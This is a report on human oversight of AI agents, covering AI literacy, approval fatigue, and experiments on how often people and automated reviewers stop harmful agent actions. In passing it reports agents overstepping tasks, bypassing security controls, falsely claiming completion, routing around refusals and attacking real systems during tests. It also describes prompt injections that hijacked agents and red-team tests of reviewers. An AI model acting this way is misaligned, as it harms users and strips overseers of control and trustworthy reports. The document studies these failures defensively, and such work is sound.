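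People who haven't been taught how an AI agent works learn by using it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users had to infer how the agent worked from its behavior, because the system gave them few clear cues beforehand. Some typed only the first step of a task, expecting to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep it from doing the wrong thing. A short course might have prevented these problems, but so might a product that showed users what it was about to do.

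Employers have no established test of whether an employee is ready to supervise an AI agent. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 studies and found no validated test for individuals that covered the full set of skills. These include granting an agent only the permissions a task needs, noticing when new evidence has overturned an approved plan, returning to a known good state after an error, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from proof that it has. Verí proposes calling these skills "agentic operational competence" but presents the concept as an unvalidated hypothesis.

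Asking users to rate their own AI literacy is not a reliable way to measure it. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The correlation was about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error included zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it is still a good reason not to treat users' confidence as evidence that they are qualified.

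*AI Literacy* (2026) raises a more political objection. It argues that current AI literacy frameworks treat the user as a consumer of AI-generated knowledge and serve the institutions that write them, which it says are typically the ones that create AI systems. Its examples fit that last claim poorly, since they come from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, none of which is a major AI developer. Anthropic's framework would have been a better example. The objection applies only partly to Nama's list, because he wants people to be able to constrain and contest an agent's actions as well as use it wisely.

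### Failures that users can learn to notice

Users of AI agents have often met more kinds of failure than they can name. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 23 kinds in Reddit posts, then surveyed 73 experienced users. When the researchers asked for an example from memory, only 36 people described a specific failure of this sort, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Participants then read short scenarios, and every kind had happened to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had met it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Literacy training that teaches people names for these failures may therefore help them recognise what they have already seen.

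The survey results are less encouraging for serious failures. Participants tended to expect more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Agents bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, and claiming to have done things they had not done were all rated severe and hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only found it plausible did. But anyone who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have answered that it had never happened to them, so the comparison may overstate how much experience helps. Mittal and colleagues also relied on participants' opinions and did not test whether they noticed failures.

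Users can learn to check an agent's work themselves. After an agent changed more of a program than it should have, one participant discarded the changes, redid the work, and from then on inspected every change directly instead of trusting the agent's summary. The office manager could do much the same by opening the deleted-items folder when the agent reports that it has removed only newsletters. This habit requires no knowledge of how language models work, and it guards against false reports whatever their cause.

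### Failures beyond the user's reach

Scrutiny works much less well when an attacker has compromised the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use secretly compromised agents for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email. Only 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts often did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

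Li and colleagues found that participants with a "security mindset", meaning healthy scepticism and a habit of making their own judgement, perceived attacks at a rate 39.5% higher than the rest. This seems to be a relative increase, in which case at most about 12% of these participants noticed an attack, since 8.6% of all participants did. Over 90% of those who perceived the risks after practising on the researchers' platform said they had become more cautious, but this doesn't show that they would notice later attacks.

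Sometimes users see no sign that anything is wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users mostly see only an agent's final reply, so an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction to mark an urgent email as read can leave the email out of an otherwise normal summary. The office manager could not learn that the email exists from reading that summary, however carefully.

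Other failures involve no user. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed attacks on real systems that also happened during tests. No ordinary user was there to approve the agents' actions in either case, and the organisations attacked had not delegated anything to the agents. Preventing such incidents is the job of the engineers who design and isolate the tests.

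Nama's leading example shows how far literacy can help against an attack users cannot see. Security researchers found instructions planted in public social-media posts that made people's OpenClaw agents send cryptocurrency without permission. Nama says the users had done nothing wrong by the standards of current AI literacy, and the attack used a channel they never saw. Better-informed users would not have seen it either, but weeks earlier they could have refused to give an agent that reads strangers' posts access to a wallet, or put only a small sum in it. The attack would still have worked on the agent, but it would have taken much less.

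That protection depends on products that let users grant some permissions and withhold others. According to Nama, the typical request for access is a single "Allow" button, with no choice of scope, no explanation of what the agent can do and no visible way to revoke permission. A well-informed office manager can recognise that this gives the agent too much access, but her only remedy is to do without the agent. Nama says that education alone cannot resolve the risks of agents, and that literacy has to develop alongside system design and regulation.

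## The view that users' working conditions matter more than their knowledge

Even a user who understands AI agents well may approve a deletion she should have rejected if the prompt is her fortieth of the afternoon. Researchers who study automation have long argued that such failures come more from the job than from the person. On this view, before training users, a company that wants better supervision should change when the agent asks them to decide, what it shows them and what their managers reward.

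### What automation leaves for people to do

The argument began with chemical plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation. This leaves the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong, but the operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

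An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long time watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet taking over in an emergency takes more skill than usual, because the process is already behaving oddly.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that without practical exercises, operators would understand and remember little of what they were taught in a classroom. If she was right, a short course on AI agents will do little for an office manager who never practises what it teaches.

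Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds must decide without that preparation.

People also struggle to keep watching a reliable system. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

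Her paper is a short argument about industrial plants, and some of it applies poorly to offices. Approving a deletion, for example, doesn't require manual skill. But the office manager still needs to know which records matter and what the agent has been doing, and she loses that knowledge if the agent handles the mail for months.

### Why AI agents are hard to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using an agent for a long time weakens the attention, judgement and skill needed to supervise it.

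One difficulty is that the user is both the agent's customer and its overseer. The office manager who wants an empty mailbox must also object to the quickest ways of emptying it.

She also has far too much to read. An agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and messages between its components, often faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

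Prompts also come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, someone who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how often users approve actions sensibly, but they show that a prompt can fail even when the user is willing to read it.

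Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Some products use past decisions to predict what a user will allow. If the office manager approves forty deletions out of tiredness, such a product could treat those approvals as evidence that she is happy for the agent to delete things.

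According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many actions, is a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

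Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents. A search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user must keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents are changing faster than research on how people think can keep up. People probably will adapt, but adapting can make them worse overseers, as it has for the practitioners who click through familiar prompts.

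### Four conditions for effective oversight

Explaining what good working conditions would achieve requires an account of when oversight works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions.

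The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the overseer only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". The office manager has little causal power if she can only approve the deletion or abandon the whole job. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user turns down a request, so even a refusal may not be enough. If she refuses to let the agent delete the supplier's folder, she also needs to know that it won't try to free the same space by stripping the attachments.

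Lack of power may also affect how people see their own knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would avert it. It would be enough for the office manager to suspect that the folder is under legal hold and know that she can ask the legal department. AI literacy can lead her to suspect this, but so can a mail system that displays the hold beside the folder's name.

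*Self-control* means being able to choose any of the available actions and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues count attention as part of it. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even though the person has the right knowledge and a working stop button. Similarly, an office manager who reads the first ten prompts carefully may have stopped reading by the fortieth.

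Finally, an overseer needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. The IT department may be sending the office manager daily warnings about the full mailbox, and her manager may want it emptied by Friday. Both give her good reasons to click yes, whether or not the folder is safe to delete.

Sterz and colleagues think competence matters through the four conditions, so they do not count it as a fifth. A competent person is more likely to notice a risk, stay attentive and use the controls well, but competence cannot make up for a stop button that doesn't work. This is the clearest reason for putting working conditions before knowledge. However, it rests on a definition, so it cannot show which of the four conditions fails most often in practice.

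### Friction before approval

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. The first, which they call strategic friction, makes users think before or while the agent acts. In one version, users commit to an answer before they see the agent's. The office manager would list the folders the company must keep before the agent shows her what it proposes to delete. Seeing the proposal first could anchor her judgement, pulling it towards what the agent suggested.

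*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of friction in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time advised them. In one design, participants answered first and could revise after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues compared these designs with immediate advice with an explanation, and with no AI.

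When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the friction designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who got only an explanation. On those meals, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 27% with friction and 8% with explanations alone, so friction recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, friction made no significant difference to accuracy. The three friction designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

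Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that clearer explanations and fuller logs would solve the problem without friction. They reply that tired users rarely study explanations, and that an explanation can make people trust a system more than they should. The result for explanations is relevant because people who received wrong advice with an explanation did far worse than people who received no advice.

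Participants found the friction designs more complex, and across the experiment, people who liked and trusted their version of the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A developer who selects designs by user preference could therefore end up with the least protective one. When the AI was wrong, friction significantly increased the rate of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, from 2% to 11%.

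A later experiment is closer to how people use agents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for five writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained an error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind a plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

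Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions most effectively reduced overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Their results support a weaker claim, because people asked these questions overrelied significantly less than people asked to consider changes to a step, but not significantly less than the control group, which had no friction. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that feedback was less accurate with the assumption questions than with no friction. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were easy and which were hard, so a coding mistake may explain its results. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that friction helps people check an agent's plan.

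Oversight also depends on which actions designers make harder. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The office manager should therefore not have to write a justification to refuse when one click is enough to approve.

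### Choosing what needs sign-off

The second group of remedies saves the user's limited attention for decisions that need it. A company might let an agent file newsletters without approval, require approval for permanent deletions and forbid it to touch legal records. Microsoft similarly told the US consultation that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person.

Letting users write such rules themselves may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or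 "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

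The main reason was that participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A rule protects the supplier's folder only if somebody is willing to choose "never". Yan compared whole designs that differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why people with fewer prompts approved more. But it is evidence against the simple idea that people will judge well once they see fewer prompts.

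Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions so that a user can review them together. This could help the office manager if the prompt lists the names of all 41 folders, but not if it shows only how many there are.

### Monitoring the overseer

A company can also measure whether its overseers are still paying attention, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, proposes that a second person inspect the work when one reviewer has approved many changes in a row.

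The most direct way to test an overseer's attention is to plant errors. For example, the agent proposes deleting a folder that the company knows it must keep, and the software blocks the deletion whatever the office manager answers. If she approves it, the company learns that her attention has slipped and can give her a break, another task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks and audits all keep working even when the overseer's judgement is failing.

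Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to aim for it. An employee who knows that the company times her reviews can leave each prompt open for a minute without reading it.

Bainbridge raised a different worry, that creating failures to keep people alert would make operators stop trusting the system. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted errors could outnumber real ones. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is a serious error and the company plants another in every 200. Users would then meet fifty planted errors for each real one, and might see every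 suspicious prompt as a test. That would still protect the folder, since someone who suspects a test refuses, but it would also slow down legitimate work and make the agent less useful.

### Training, workload and roles

Training is the fourth group, so this view partly overlaps with the case for AI literacy. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The office manager might sort a week's mail herself every few months to keep up her knowledge of which suppliers and contracts matter. Bainbridge had proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

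Training is necessary on both views. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and training is the only one they link to all four of their conditions. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to step in. The two sides disagree mainly about what to teach. Nama would teach people how agents and permissions work, while Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on practising the task and noticing when one's own attention is failing.

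The fifth group is workload. Companies can enforce breaks, split long tasks into shifts, or rotate people between supervising an agent and doing the work themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* also recommends rotation. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% came to approve more. But Bainbridge's account of the control room implies a drawback to rotation. Someone who takes over halfway through a clear-out needs time to find out what the agent has already done before she can judge its next request.

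Evidence that pressure makes people accept more bad advice is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. It may have made the bias more severe by drawing people's judgements closer to the wrong output. The experiment tested time pressure rather than tiredness, so it provides little evidence about the effect of breaks.

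The last group is role design, which includes not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best job candidates and also check that an AI screening system treats applicants fairly. Her two duties conflict if she can only correct an unfair ranking by inviting candidates who look weaker. The office manager has a similar conflict, which is another reason to let the legal department approve such deletions, since the lawyers have no stake in how full the mailbox is.

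The people who approve the AI's work still need a job worth doing. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the skills it demands. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were there to stop them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers autonomy, a stimulating task and the chance to master it, partly because people who find their work satisfying may be more motivated to do it well.

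Many of these remedies assume an employer. Someone who uses an agent at home cannot rotate with a colleague or hand approvals to someone with no stake in the outcome, and nobody schedules her breaks. She depends on what the developer builds into the product, such as a working stop control, readable prompts and some friction before serious actions. Developers can provide all of these, but if customers prefer a smoother product, adding friction may drive them to a competitor.

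## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the harmful ones?

A permission prompt protects the supplier's folder only if the office manager refuses. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people refuse when they should.

Refusing a harmful action is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Refusing a harmless action is a false alarm. An overseer who refused everything would catch every harmful action, but the agent would do no work, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. An approval rate alone means even less. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the invented example earlier, a perfect overseer approves 99.99% of prompts, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who accepts every prompt without reading it.

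### Anthropic's experiment

When Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, it published an experiment comparing the reviewer with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

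The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in their sessions. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

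Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product that had commercial benefits. It says teams using the reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own work to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. I would therefore not treat 13.6% as the rate for all users, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for this alone to explain.

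Anthropic doesn't report how often people or the reviewer raised false alarms in the experiment. In an earlier post, it reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the employee wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Few of the testers in the experiment were that careful, but it cannot show how many real users are.

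### What a person adds to the reviewer

A company could use both safeguards and run a command only if the person and the reviewer both allow it. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped another 137. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (800 + 6 + 137), or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person, who has to answer every prompt, raises the share by about half a percentage point.

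If testers had refused 13.6% of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, as they did overall, they would have caught about 16 instead of six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to catch, which makes a person a weak backup when the reviewer fails.

A person is a better backup when they know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that a folder is under legal hold. Testers in Anthropic's experiment had little chance to use such knowledge, because the commands were clearly dangerous in themselves and the testers were not working on projects they knew. The experiment therefore probably understates what a person with such knowledge can add, though these figures don't show by how much.

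### Hits and false alarms in other experiments

In studies by independent researchers, people have caught a larger share of harmful actions, mostly in easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each answered 12 approval requests from an agent. Half of the requested actions would have broken a restriction the user had set. For example, a user might allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look right, but the file contains the full invoice records.

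Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The rates below follow from the numbers of approvals that Hossain and colleagues report.

| What the prompt showed | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
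| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 24.2% | 14.2% |

People with more evidence refused more harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones. They might have become better at telling the two apart, or just readier to refuse. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies such decisions, separates these possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

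d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that someone refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. For the pooled figures in the table, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the organised evidence, so people got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also became more willing to refuse.

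Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence rather than from organising it. Hossain and colleagues cannot rule out that organising the same facts made no difference, because the plausible range for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds with the organised evidence and 16 seconds with the short description. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes.

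Even with the short description, Hossain's volunteers caught harmful requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that harmful requests were so common in Hossain's study. The volunteers had no task other than judging 12 requests, half of them harmful, while Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task and met one dangerous command among many safe ones. Hossain and colleagues expect people to pay less attention when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary work.

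Yan's experiment on permission rules had a similar advantage, since 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let 94.1% of the requested ones go ahead, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The blocking rate varied widely between unrequested actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan counts approving the call as a miss because the task did not require it, but some of those 30 people may have been glad of it. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements about what an agent should be free to do.

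### Errors that people don't notice

An agent can also do harm through finished work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), even though the instructions had explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They readily identified faulty code when the checks failed.

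Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases with a confidence rating, they rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' claim that overseers need domain knowledge, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

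A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If alertness fades that quickly, a company would have to plant errors often to keep its overseers attentive.

Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to a correct result either. In a small study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent on three web tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared ways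 to oversee agents that use a computer and found something similar. The choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Supervision has worked better against manipulative web designs, such as pages with unwanted options already selected. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for such designs when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. A supervisor may therefore catch a bad step but miss a better option or a warning elsewhere on the screen.

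### When people see only the flagged cases

The gain of half a percentage point applies when a person sees every action. Many proposals would have the automated reviewer send the person only the actions it finds suspicious, which changes how many prompts the person gets and what they can contribute.

Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the reviewer flags 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. These two rates come from different tests, so the result is only an illustration. In a million actions, the reviewer would flag 89 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so the person would answer about 4,100 prompts instead of a million. About one prompt in 46 would be harmful, instead of one in 10,000. The person would have far more reason to read each prompt, and more time to do it.

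However, the person never sees the other 11 harmful actions, so they cannot catch them. The person can release harmless actions that the reviewer stopped, but may release harmful ones too. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, or 85%. Someone who approved flagged actions at the same rate would release 76 of the 89 harmful ones, leaving the company much worse off than if it had let the reviewer decide.

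Older evidence suggests that adding a person can make a good system worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments came before today's agents, so they can't establish how a person should share approvals with a reviewer, but they are evidence against assuming that a second judge always helps.

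The testers' 85% may not apply to flagged cases, because the testers had no warning that anything was wrong. Yan's experiment comes closer to testing such cases. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw all 18. But reviewing ten prompts is not much less work than reviewing 18, and the prompts described the actions without giving any reason for concern.

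An explicit warning may help more. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, 8.6% of participants who saw a general disclaimer at the start noticed a problem, compared with 25% of those interrupted by an alert when suspicious output appeared. However, the paper gives inconsistent sizes for these groups.

Hossain and colleagues propose sending a case to a person when their automated monitor answers "unknown" because it lacks evidence. The person would also be told what evidence is missing. The office manager, for example, could be told that the agent was unable to determine whether the company must keep the supplier's records. Hossain and colleagues did not test this arrangement with people.

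### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

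The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no, at least when deciding what the agent should do next. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, and the user knows best whether it matches what they wanted. Judging a command in the middle of the work may require technical knowledge the user lacks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give a reviewer the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a single line with a raw command, gives the least.

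A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The first three problems may simply be more common than risky commands, but a person who knows the goal is also well placed to notice them.

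In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who closely reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. The survey relied on developers' own reports of their habits, so it did not measure how many harmful actions they approved.

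The 39% is limited evidence of good judgement, because a user may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, or how many harmful plans users approved. And a plan can't show everything that will happen later. If a plan says "Clear out folders that nobody has opened for two years", the office manager has a good chance to say that supplier records must stay. If she approves it without thinking of them, she still depends on a later prompt that names the folder.

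### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, a level it illustrates with deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level it tested.

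These sessions involved real projects, which the experiment lacked. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose the reviewer may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 sessions with the reviewer, there would be about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with the reviewer, reversing the order. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. It also used a model to grade the sessions, and the model may have misjudged what users meant to allow.

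A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. For those users, the alternative to an automated reviewer was often no review rather than manual approval.

Anthropic says the reviewer matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but two of the outside tests it cites did not include people. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the reviewer, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the other, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to redirect agents with prompt injections, and none succeeded against the Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so the reviewer had little left to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because the success rate fell from 19%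 with full access to about 6% with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but the August figures all come from Claude Code. The reviewer may be less reliable with an office mailbox than with a software project.

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the company still advises reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. An engineer who sets aside time to check one change to a system she knows is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic's experiment did not measure how well people do the engineer's kind of review.

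## Does AI literacy make people rely on AI more wisely?

If users approve harmful actions partly because they know too little about AI, teaching them well should help them judge its output. Researchers have mostly tested this on chatbot answers, because it is much easier to mark an answer right or wrong than to assess a series of actions an agent takes in someone's email. Some lessons have changed how people behave, but a lesson can make people doubt AI more without helping them see when it is wrong.

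### Measuring reliance

People can rely on AI badly by accepting wrong answers, which is overreliance, or by rejecting right ones, which is underreliance. Researchers measure each as a rate:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Someone who did this perfectly would score zero on both measures. Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude, and a person can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer.

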